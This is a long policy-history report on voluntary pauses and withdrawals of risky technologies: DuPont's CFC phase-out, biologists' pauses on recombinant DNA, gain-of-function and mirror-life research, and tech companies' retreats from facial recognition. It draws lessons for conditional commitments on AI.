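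Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss from chlorofluorocarbons. In 1974, DuPont vice president Raymond McCarthy told Congress that the idea was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990).

### What DuPont promised

DuPont's chairman wrote in the advertisements that the company was "prepared to stop production" if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard from ozone depletion. The company made a firmer promise in testimony to Congress, saying it "will stop production" if "credible scientific data" showed that CFCs threatened health. Smith (1998), who analyzed the ethics of the company's conduct, quotes both versions. DuPont did not specify in either version how much ozone loss would count, whether a prediction would be enough, or who would decide.

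The promise was easy to make, and Smith argues that it helped hold off regulation. DuPont asked Congress and the agencies to wait two or three years for better science. It helped pay for that science, spending an average of about $1 million a year on atmospheric research between 1972 and 1982. It also warned that CFC-related industries employed 200,000 Americans and contributed more than $8 billion a year to the economy.

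In 1975, before the federal ban, Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other large companies followed. The same year, a federal task force called CFC emissions "a legitimate cause for concern". Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* describes how Congress dealt first with uses that had readily available substitutes. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols. American consumption fell by half, and DuPont lost about a third of its CFC business, according to Smith.

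European governments rejected the American approach, and European producers went on selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 percent of the global market because of the ban. The ban also left them with idle plants and little power to raise prices. DuPont concluded that any further rules should apply to every country.

### The substitute program stops and starts again

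In 1980, after a National Academy of Sciences report predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16 percent of the ozone layer, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to restrict other uses. DuPont helped organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which brought together the companies that made CFCs and the many businesses that used them. Linden (1993), in *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield*, attributes the alliance's success to small businesses in every congressional district, which had more influence on lawmakers than a few chemical companies did.

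In 1982 and 1983 the Academy lowered its estimates of ozone loss, to between 2 and 4 percent according to Maxwell and Briscoe, and the new Reagan administration disliked regulation. DuPont had spent $15 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, but it nearly stopped the work after Reagan's election.

Richard Heckert, who later became DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". He had a point, since few customers would pay more for a replacement while CFCs were legal and cheap. But dropping the research made the promise harder to keep, because without substitutes DuPont could stop making CFCs only by leaving its customers without a refrigerant.

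The lower estimates of ozone loss were based on the assumption that annual CFC production would not rise. DuPont's representatives encouraged that assumption by telling scientists and officials that the market was mature. When the atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone said in a 1984 talk that the market was growing, a DuPont manager attacked his figures. Cicerone was right, because output rose by roughly 7 percent a year after a sharp fall in 1982.

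DuPont officials told Linden that until 1986, when the EPA confronted the industry with three independent studies, they did not know the market would grow. Robert Watson, a NASA scientist who had believed the company's assurances, later accused it of "stating lies". A DuPont manager defended the company to Linden by saying that the market looked flat if one smoothed the figures for 1980 to 1983, a period that included the sharp fall of 1982. That does not settle whether the company lied, but as the world's largest producer, it was better placed than anyone to notice that sales were rising again.

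In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, a far larger and faster loss than any model had predicted. They could not yet show that CFCs had caused it, but the discovery revived public concern. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to act on CFCs, and the agency agreed in a settlement to decide on domestic production by 1986. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* argues that the settlement pressed the Reagan administration to seek a treaty, because otherwise only American companies would have to stop using CFCs.

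In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modeled the effect of growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September, DuPont called for a worldwide limit on CFC emissions. In its statement, the company did not mention the Antarctic ozone hole and maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard. It also said companies could introduce substitutes in volume within about five years if they had the right incentives. DuPont resumed its own research on substitutes at about this time.

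### A treaty that bound competitors

The Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted in September 1987, required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. The United States had first proposed a 95 percent cut and then retreated, according to a New Jersey Institute of Technology timeline. DuPont would have preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, but it supported the treaty because the likely alternative was a faster phase-out imposed only on American producers, and because American officials assured it that European companies would gain no advantage.

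If DuPont had stopped alone in 1986, its customers could have bought CFCs from competitors such as Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain. DuPont would have lost the business, with little benefit to the atmosphere. Under the Protocol, producers in every participating country had to cut back. The limits also made substitutes worth developing, since customers could no longer count on a cheap supply of CFCs. European producers also saw this, and worried that DuPont had changed its position because it had already made a technical breakthrough.

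Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate years later that perhaps the treaty's most extraordinary aspect was that governments had accepted large costs to prevent dangers that rested on theories "rather than on proven facts" (Benedick 2005). Governments had therefore acted on weaker evidence than DuPont demanded. Even after supporting the treaty, the company maintained that the science justified a limit on CFCs but not an immediate reduction.

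### February and March 1988

On February 22, 1988, Senators Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger wrote to DuPont, challenging it to honor its promise from the 1970s. Heckert, by then the chairman, repeated the promise in his March 4 reply but wrote that scientific evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

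On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists assembled by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent since 1969, and by up to 6 percent in winter. Earlier models had predicted such losses only in the long term. By then, aircraft measurements over Antarctica had also linked the ozone hole there to chlorine.

McFarland, the only panel member from industry, was helping to review the evidence when Heckert declared it insufficient, although Heckert may not have known what the panel was about to report. Once the findings were public, McFarland and Steed advised the head of the Freon division that the ozone layer could not recover unless companies almost completely stopped making CFCs.

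DuPont's senior managers accepted the advice within a week. On March 24 the company announced "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of the most damaging CFCs. It gave no end date but hoped to have substitutes for refrigeration within five years. It also published an analysis showing that, under the treaty it had supported six months earlier, the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century.

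Company officials denied that the senators' letter had influenced them. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* noted that they visited several senators that day to explain the new policy, but not Stafford, who had instigated the letter.

### Why DuPont stopped

CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, only 2 percent of DuPont's sales. The company wrote in 1992 that ending production would have "no meaningful impact on our financial results". DuPont could have afforded to stop years earlier, so the small size of the business cannot explain why it acted in 1988.

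DuPont credited the science for its decision. A manager, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. The dates partly support this account, because Heckert refused on March 4 and reversed himself 20 days later, and the panel's report was the most important new evidence in between. But managers may not have needed to discuss money that week. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had already worked out in 1986 that its future lay with substitutes, and that the report only sped up the change. Mike Harris of ICI was unimpressed by the announcement and said it had been clear for some time that these CFCs would disappear.

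DuPont had a strong commercial reason to switch to substitutes. It expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs. They were difficult to make, so there would be fewer competitors, and the coolant was such a small part of the cost of a refrigerator that buyers would hardly notice the increase. In September 1988 the company announced a substitute for a use that accounted for about 40 percent of American CFC consumption, and it hoped to reach the new markets before its rivals (Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone*).

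Still, DuPont acted as if it was unsure of these profits. According to Smith, it spent less than half its usual share of revenue on substitute research until the governments had signed the Protocol. It seems to have waited for them to create the market before investing heavily. By 1993 it had put more than $500 million into alternatives.

The profits were also less secure than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water or to processes that needed no cleaning, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and set limits on some of the substitutes.

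DuPont's patents on CFCs running out is unlikely to be why it supported a ban, although some observers have suggested this. Smith dates their expiry to the 1940s, and DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had not influenced them.

Reputation probably affected how quickly and publicly DuPont acted. Its vice president for external affairs warned colleagues that a competitor might announce a withdrawal first, and wanted DuPont to get most of the credit. The senators had also made the old promise embarrassing for a company that prided itself on its environmental record. Legal liability seems less important, since neither Smith nor Maxwell and Briscoe mention any claim for damages over CFCs, and a patient with skin cancer could hardly have traced the disease to one company's CFCs.

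The treaty probably mattered most to DuPont's decision. Had the company stopped production without it, DuPont would have lost sales to foreign rivals and found few buyers for its expensive substitutes. The panel's report and the senators' letter help explain why the company promised a total phase-out in March 1988 instead of following the treaty's slower schedule.

### A promise whose maker judges its condition

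The Ozone Trends Panel established that ozone was disappearing, but DuPont had kept for itself the decision about whether its condition was met. Some of its earlier refusals were reasonable, because the Academy had lowered its estimates in the early 1980s. But DuPont had a financial interest in the answer and had left itself free to choose the standard of proof.

In practice, the company waited for measured ozone losses before acting. In its 1986 statement, it still relied on measurements showing no lasting change in total global ozone. This was a poor test because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. By the time instruments could detect the damage, billions of pounds were already in the air and would keep destroying ozone whatever DuPont did. The company's scientists later acknowledged to Linden that researchers had largely settled in the 1970s how long CFCs last. Yet as late as 1982,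 one of them was still arguing in print that CFCs were short-lived.

Smith proposes that companies publish objective standards of proof in advance and stop if the evidence meets them. DuPont could have promised, for example, to stop making CFCs if the Academy predicted an ozone loss above some percentage. That would have made it harder for DuPont to change its standard later. But a threshold of 10 percent would have required DuPont to stop after the 16 percent estimate and allowed it to start again a few years later, when the estimate had fallen. A company would also need to say in advance what happens when the science changes, and to let somebody else apply the standard. Anthropic's conditional commitments on AI raise the same problem.

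The promise gave three senators something specific to hold DuPont to, and it made Heckert's refusal look bad within days. But for most of those thirteen years, it probably helped DuPont more than it restrained the company, because it made further regulation seem less urgent.

The delay was harmful. Linden reports that companies worldwide produced nearly 19 billion pounds of CFCs between 1978 and 1988. If DuPont made about a quarter of that, in line with its market share, it produced nearly 5 billion pounds. It could not have avoided all of this, since refrigerators needed a coolant and substitutes took years to test. But DuPont estimated in 1986 that substitutes could be ready in five years with the right incentives. If the company and regulators had kept up their efforts after 1980, substitutes might have reached the market in the mid-1980s.

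### Production after the announcement

DuPont continued to make CFCs for at least seven years after it promised to stop. At first it resisted a faster timetable. In January 1990 it testified that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. That June, governments meeting in London agreed to end production by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries. In 1991, when its own substitutes were further along, DuPont urged the EPA to speed up the phaseout. President George H. W. Bush then set a deadline of the end of 1995, earlier than the July 1996 date DuPont had warned against.

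By the mid-1990s DuPont had cut its production for sale by 75 percent from the 1986 level and had stopped making CFCs in Europe and Canada. It had planned to finish by the end of 1994 but continued into 1995, saying that the American government had asked it to. Some customers, including carmakers, did not want to redesign their equipment early. Smith writes that DuPont was still making reduced quantities in 1996.

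Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes how governments amended the Protocol in 2016 to reduce HFCs too.

Outsiders can check compliance with the ban partly by measuring the air. Scientists noticed an unexpected rise in CFC-11, one of the banned compounds, and concluded that somebody was making it illegally. The Daily Climate's *Ozone and alcohol* says many clues pointed to China. Inspectors looking for a hidden weapons laboratory have no comparable signal.

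The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites projections from the 2022 international assessment. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

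The size of the Antarctic ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributed the 2026 hole's size to unusual weather and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. It also said the hole would have been larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at the peak they reached in 2000.

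Chemical companies may still delay the ozone layer's recovery. They use some ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other products, and some of this material leaks into the air. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that rising emissions from this source, together with space debris, could delay full recovery by up to a decade, to the 2070s.

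## Biologists pause risky experiments and resume them

DuPont agreed to stop only after instruments had measured damage to the ozone layer. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments before anyone had been hurt or knew whether the danger was real. Biologists have paused risky work several times since then, and most of these pauses ended with rules for continuing it.

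### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. The joined DNA, called recombinant DNA, became the basis of genetic engineering. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned an experiment that might have put genes from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus caused tumors in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people.

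In July 1974, Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiments: those that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and those that would give them DNA from animal viruses. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had just developed the main technique, so the request applied to their own work. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to write guidelines and called for an international meeting.

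Academic laboratories seem to have complied, although nobody inspected them. The Soviet biological weapons program was starting to use genetic engineering in the same years, and a letter in a scientific journal had no influence on it.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. About 150 people came, mostly molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and some journalists. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to lift the halt. Others thought some experiments too dangerous to do at all. The lawyers warned that scientists could be liable if someone fell ill. On the last day, most participants agreed to resume the work under precautions that increased with the estimated danger, and to keep deferring the riskiest experiments. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. NIH issued its guidelines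 in June 1976.

The organizers had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering genes off the agenda. This made agreement easier, but it also meant that the people who most wanted to do the experiments decided which risks to discuss. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months and appointed a panel of residents to study the question. The panel let the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards. Its members had no stake in the research and still came to much the same conclusion as the scientists, which is some evidence that the scientists had not simply acted in their own interest.

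Studies in the late 1970s suggested that the weakened bacteria were very unlikely to spread, and NIH relaxed its rules. The rules have lasted far longer than the halt. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and cut requirements for low-risk research.

### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. That year two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made versions that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIH had helped pay for both projects. The researchers wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic. Critics feared that the modified virus might escape from a laboratory and start one,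 or that someone would use the papers as instructions for making it.

The first dispute was over publication. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research others could misuse, recommended that the journals leave out key details. The next month Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause. They defended the experiments and presented the pause as time for governments and the public to discuss them.

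The pause lasted a year, until the researchers ended it in January 2013. Meanwhile, the advisory board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, and the journals had published both by the end of June 2012. The researchers had stopped making new viruses, but the knowledge that had caused the alarm spread anyway. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the US government released new policies for research on H5N1 and other dangerous pathogens in February 2013.

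### The funding pause of 2014

Two accidents in government laboratories revived the issue. In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, believing they were dead. In July, researchers found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a Food and Drug Administration cold room. Neither accident involved experiments like Fouchier's, but the embarrassment led officials to reexamine related work. Similarly, the embarrassing accident that killed sheep in Utah in 1968 led officials to reexamine biological weapons, even though those weapons were not involved.

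On October 17, 2014, the White House stopped new funding for studies that could make influenza or the coronaviruses behind the respiratory diseases SARS and MERS more dangerous. It also asked scientists already doing such work to halt voluntarily, according to MPR News' *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014). Such work is often called gain-of-function research because it gives a microbe a new or stronger ability.

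NIH identified 21 projects that contained experiments subject to the pause, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. NIH later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, its director, Francis Collins, said when the pause ended. Almost half of the projects had therefore resumed before the government decided whether they should.

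The pause was to last until the government had weighed the risks and benefits. In 2016 the advisory board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need more oversight. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, adopted a review system for that subset, and NIH lifted the pause.

### Four reviews

Under the 2017 system, an agency that wanted to fund a project first decided whether the project was "reasonably anticipated" to create or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, meaning a microbe that could already cause a pandemic and that researchers had made more transmissible or more harmful. If so, the agency sent the proposal to a review group in the department, which weighed the risks and benefits and asked whether a safer method could answer the same question. The agency could reject the group's advice.

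The group reviewed four projects before the system ended, according to *Research Reviews*, a page kept by the department's preparedness office, ASPR. Two were bird flu projects that NIH had first funded in 2013. The 2014 pause had stopped their riskiest experiments, and the researchers had spent the money on other work within the same grants. The group approved both with changes, and NIH released the funds in 2019. The other two projects were referred in 2019 and 2024. The group found their dangerous parts unacceptable as proposed, and NIH did not fund those parts.

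Critics thought four was far too few. The advisory board itself reported that NIH referred few projects for closer scrutiny, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know. From late 2017 to mid-2024, NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved the 15 most closely watched pathogens and toxins, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Comparing that figure with four exaggerates the gap, since most work on a dangerous microbe does not make it more dangerous. But outsiders cannot tell how many projects NIH should have referred. GAO found in 2023 that the department had never defined "reasonably anticipated", so officials could interpret it as they liked. By December 2025 the department still had not acted on that finding.

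The rule also let the agency that wanted to fund the work make the first decision. DuPont had similarly decided for itself whether the evidence on ozone met the company's condition.

### The order of May 2025

By 2024 the COVID-19 pandemic had turned gain-of-function research into a partisan issue, because some people believed that the virus had come from a laboratory. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a stricter policy and gave laboratories a year to prepare. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's rules, gave the policy an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller 2024). On May 5, 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*).

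Trump's order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a new policy. The suspension applied to work with any infectious agent or toxin, whereas the 2014 pause had covered three named diseases. Research was covered if it could seriously harm society and might have one of seven results, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency would not accept requests for exceptions.

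NIH staff searched the agency's grants for projects that might fit the definition, then removed those they judged safe from the list. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list. In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH defended the order and accused the staff of having "inappropriately made an assessment". In July 2025 NIH suspended more than 40 projects. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them. Many of these studies looked for the genes that let the bacterium survive antibiotics, and some tried to weaken it. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so it is an odd target for a rule meant to prevent pandemics.

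Reason (2025) reported that the White House had missed its September deadline. The White House issued the policy in July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) permanently bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that either seeks one of the seven results or runs a substantial risk of producing one. Scientists must assess their own proposals, and a single independent body will review the doubtful ones. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

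Even supporters of tighter control were unsure what the policy would stop. Lipsitch thought agencies could apply it in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology argued that the ban would make responding to future outbreaks harder, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

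In September 2026 the Chinese news site Huxiu reported that 40 projects were still on hold. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), they stay on hold until the agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up the review body. The policy gives the agencies 120 days for the guidance in one place and 180 in another, so it is due in either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. Universities have until January to create the committees that must help assess the risks and benefits of a doubtful proposal before it goes to an agency. Some projects will therefore probably stay suspended into 2027, although the order originally allowed four months for a new policy.

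For the experiments it bans, the policy comes closer to termination than any earlier measure on virus research, but it ends only the funding. Laboratories can keep their virus samples, the 2012 papers are still in print, and researchers still know how to do the work.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. A mirror organism would be built from the forms that natural life does not use. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defenses of people, animals and plants, and that few natural predators could control them. They recommended that nobody try to create such bacteria and that funders not fund attempts to do so. Some of them had been working toward mirror life, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up that goal.

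These scientists stopped before anyone had made a mirror bacterium, which they thought was at least ten years away, so there was no product to withdraw and no large staff to dismiss. Researchers could also continue to make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs and cannot reproduce. Stopping was a much smaller sacrifice than closing a working program, although Adamala and a few others did give up a central research aim.

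The mirror life group also reversed DuPont's burden of proof. DuPont promised to stop if evidence showed its product was harmful, while the group wanted nobody to start unless compelling evidence showed mirror life would be safe. That standard is much easier to accept for something that nobody yet sells or depends on.

The funding ban in the US policy of July 2026 covers the creation of mirror organisms. No government has yet outlawed the work, according to Huxiu, and scientists disagree about whether any should.

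### Why biologists could stop

The research was easier to pause because so much of its funding came from NIH, which calls itself the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. NIH can stop a project by changing the terms of a grant, without a new law or a court case. The recombinant DNA rules have worked this way since 1976. An institution that takes NIH money for such research has to follow them (NIH, 2026). NIH's funding also gave it influence abroad, including over Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands.

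That influence is weaker over laboratories that do not need the money. The 2026 policy does not ban privately funded work, though universities that receive federal funds must report it each year. A new federal policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA has the same gap, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

The communities were also small. In 1974, eleven people could speak for much of a new field, and in 2012 the 39 researchers who signed a letter came from many of the leading flu laboratories. Scientists in each field knew one another, reviewed one another's papers and grant applications, and would probably have heard if someone had broken the pause. Anyone who broke it would have risked their reputation, which mattered more than a few months' lead.

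Academic careers depend on publication, and publishing an experiment that broke a pause would reveal the violation, so scientists had less reason to cheat. A pause that applies to everyone also leaves competitors roughly where they were relative to one another. Neither factor restrains a military laboratory, which does not publish, or a company that can profit from a result without explaining how it got it.

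The scientists also lost fairly little by stopping, as long as they kept their grants. The two bird flu projects halted in 2014 could spend their money on safer experiments. The suspensions of 2025 cut off funding altogether, and scientific societies protested within weeks. Biologists probably also objected more strongly because outsiders had imposed this halt and because it covered a lot of work they considered safe.

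### Whether the pauses worked

Recombinant DNA research is the best argument for the pauses. Scientists stopped because they did not know how dangerous the work was, and they resumed under strict rules that NIH loosened as evidence came in. A permanent ban would have been a serious mistake, because the research has produced human insulin and many other medicines and has caused no known epidemic. Later pauses stopped the riskiest work in two bird flu projects for more than four years, and the review system that followed kept NIH from funding dangerous experiments in two other projects.

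Skeptics can reply that the pauses mainly helped scientists get permission for the work. In 1975 and 2013, people who wanted to do the experiments had a large say in when to resume. The rules reassured the public and helped prevent legislation. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s and passed none of them. After the 2014 pause, the government created a review system that NIH rarely used. In 2019, NIH released money for both halted bird flu projects that went through it.

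The skeptics are more persuasive about bird flu than about recombinant DNA. In 1974 the main question was whether the modified bacteria could survive and spread, which experiments could answer. The dispute over bird flu was mostly about whether the knowledge was worth a risk that everyone admitted, and waiting a year could not settle that. It was still unsettled in 2026, when GAO found no broad agreement on how far such research had directly led to vaccines or treatments. Neither the researchers in 2012 nor the government in 2014 said in advance what finding would make them stop for good.

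## Technology companies withdraw facial recognition, and some bring it back

Between 2020 and 2022, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta gave up parts of their facial recognition businesses. NIH could halt virus research because it paid for much of it, but nobody had similar power over these companies. They withdrew a working AI product that people were already using, so this case resembles frontier models more closely than any of the weapons programs do. By the end of 2024, IBM and Meta had taken up facial recognition again.

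Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called a template. Two pictures of the same person should give similar templates, and the software reports a match if the similarity passes a chosen threshold. A phone that unlocks for its owner compares one face with one stored template. Police usually need one-to-many matching, which compares a suspect's photo with a whole database. Small error rates matter much more in these searches. If the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000, a search of a million photos will produce about ten false matches. Accurate software is also dangerous, because a government could use it to identify everyone at a protest.

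### What each company gave up

IBM withdrew first, on June 8, 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that IBM no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). He also opposed anyone's use of the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Because he specified "general purpose" software, IBM could still build systems for particular customers, and he did not promise to destroy the underlying software.

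Two days later Amazon barred police from using the facial recognition in Rekognition, its image analysis service, for one year. It hoped Congress would use the time to pass rules, and it exempted groups that look for missing children and trafficking victims. In May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely, without explanation, according to Computer Weekly. The moratorium covers only police use of Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations. Other customers can still buy face comparison, and police can still buy the rest of the service.

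Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said on June 11 that the company did not sell facial recognition to US police departments and would not do so until there was a national law. By his account, then, Microsoft was not giving up any existing police sales. In June 2022 it did withdraw products it was selling, which were tools meant to infer people's emotions, age and gender from their faces. Microsoft said that experts did not agree on what "emotions" meant, let alone on how to read them from a face. It closed the tools to new customers at once and gave existing customers a year. It kept some of these abilities for an app that describes the world to blind people. Microsoft also kept selling face identification, but as a restricted release for which customers had to apply.

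Meta, then better known as Facebook, made the largest withdrawal. Its software had recognized people in photos and videos and suggested their names. In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021) announced on November 2 that Meta would shut this system down and delete more than a billion facial recognition templates. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in. Blind users lost a feature that named people in photo descriptions, although it had worked in only about 4 percent of photos.

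Meta still planned to use facial recognition to help people recover locked accounts, verify their identity and unlock devices, and to keep exploring versions that ran on a person's own device. It also kept DeepFace, the software behind the system, according to JURIST's *Facebook shuts down facial recognition program following $650M settlement* (2021). According to a *New York Times* report quoted in Techdirt's *Surprising, But Important*, a Meta spokesman said the company had not ruled out facial recognition in future products.

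### Bias, protests and lawsuits

Researchers had spent two years documenting unequal error rates. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that classified faces by gender. IBM's product was wrong about 35 percent of the time for darker-skinned women and almost never for lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji then found a similar gap in Amazon's Rekognition. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with police mug shots, the software wrongly matched 28 of them (Vanian, 2020, *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*). Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold instead of the stricter one Amazon recommended for police.

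This research gave the companies a reason to improve their products, and some did. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the gender test, IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by half, and Microsoft's from about 21 percent to under 2 percent. Better accuracy strengthens the other main objection, that governments will use the technology to watch people.

The protests best explain why three companies acted within four days. Amazon's employees had been asking it to scale back Rekognition since 2018, according to The Verge's *Amazon extends ban on police use of its facial recognition software*. Civil society groups and some investors had also pressed it for years, according to Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*. Amazon defended the product throughout, and a 2019 shareholder proposal to stop selling it to governments won only about 2 percent of the vote. By June 2020,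 however, millions of people were angry about racism in policing, and they could easily direct that anger at a company that sold the police a tool with a known racial bias.

Lawsuits mattered more to Meta. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get written consent before it collects someone's face template, and lets individuals sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A company that negligently collects templates of a million people could therefore owe $1 billion. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a class action under this law. Facial recognition was also among the concerns when the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion over privacy in 2019, according to *New York Times* reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *Facebook to Switch Off Facial Recognition System and Delete Associated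 Data*.

Only the Texas attorney general can sue under the state's biometric law, which allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Texas sued Meta in February 2022, three months after the company announced it would shut down its facial recognition system, and Meta settled for $1.4 billion in July 2024. The shutdown kept the potential penalties from growing, but Meta still had to pay for the years when the system was running.

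Privacy liability is a poor explanation for why companies limited sales to police. The Illinois law exempts contractors while they work for state or local government, so selling to a police department carried much less legal risk than tagging faces in users' photos.

### How little the companies lost

None of the four companies published revenue figures for facial recognition, but it was clearly a minor product for all of them. CNBC reported in 2020 that it brought IBM little revenue. The *Washington Post* found in 2019 that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early police user of Rekognition, paid Amazon about $7 a month for its searches. Photo tagging earned Facebook nothing directly. Forrester's *Facebook Shuts Down Face Recognition System On Its Platform* suggested that the costs of keeping facial recognition might have come to outweigh the expected benefits. Facebook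 could afford the $650 million settlement, which was less than 1 percent of its 2020 revenue, but that was a lot to pay for a convenience feature.

The technology companies also held back regardless of what their competitors did. DuPont had waited for a treaty that bound its rivals, but the technology companies could leave the police market to specialists with little effect on their own business.

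### IBM's contract with the British government

On June 28, 2023, IBM signed a contract to build a fingerprint and face matching system for Britain's Home Office, the ministry responsible for borders and policing. The Home Office's award notice (2023) lists five stages, beginning with police fingerprints and ending with facial matching for law enforcement. The contract lasts five years, with an option for three more. The government valued it at £65.7 million in the notice but later corrected the figure to £54.7 million, or about $70 million.

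IBM denied breaking its promise. A spokesman said that the company still did not offer general purpose facial recognition and that the British system could not take in video, which it would need to pick faces out of a crowd. That defense fits the wording of the 2020 letter but fits IBM's later statements poorly. In September 2020 the company had described one-to-many matching, which the British system does, as the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance", as reported by Wilding in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. IBM's copy of Krishna's letter seems to have disappeared from its website in early 2022, according to TechSpot.

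IBM probably does not supply the recognition software itself. The algorithm that the government intends to use for a new national facial matching service comes from Idemia, a French specialist, and the government published tests of it in December 2025 (Home Office, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm*, 2025). If that service runs on IBM's platform, as the contract's stages suggest, IBM can say it sells no facial recognition algorithm even though it builds the system that lets police use one.

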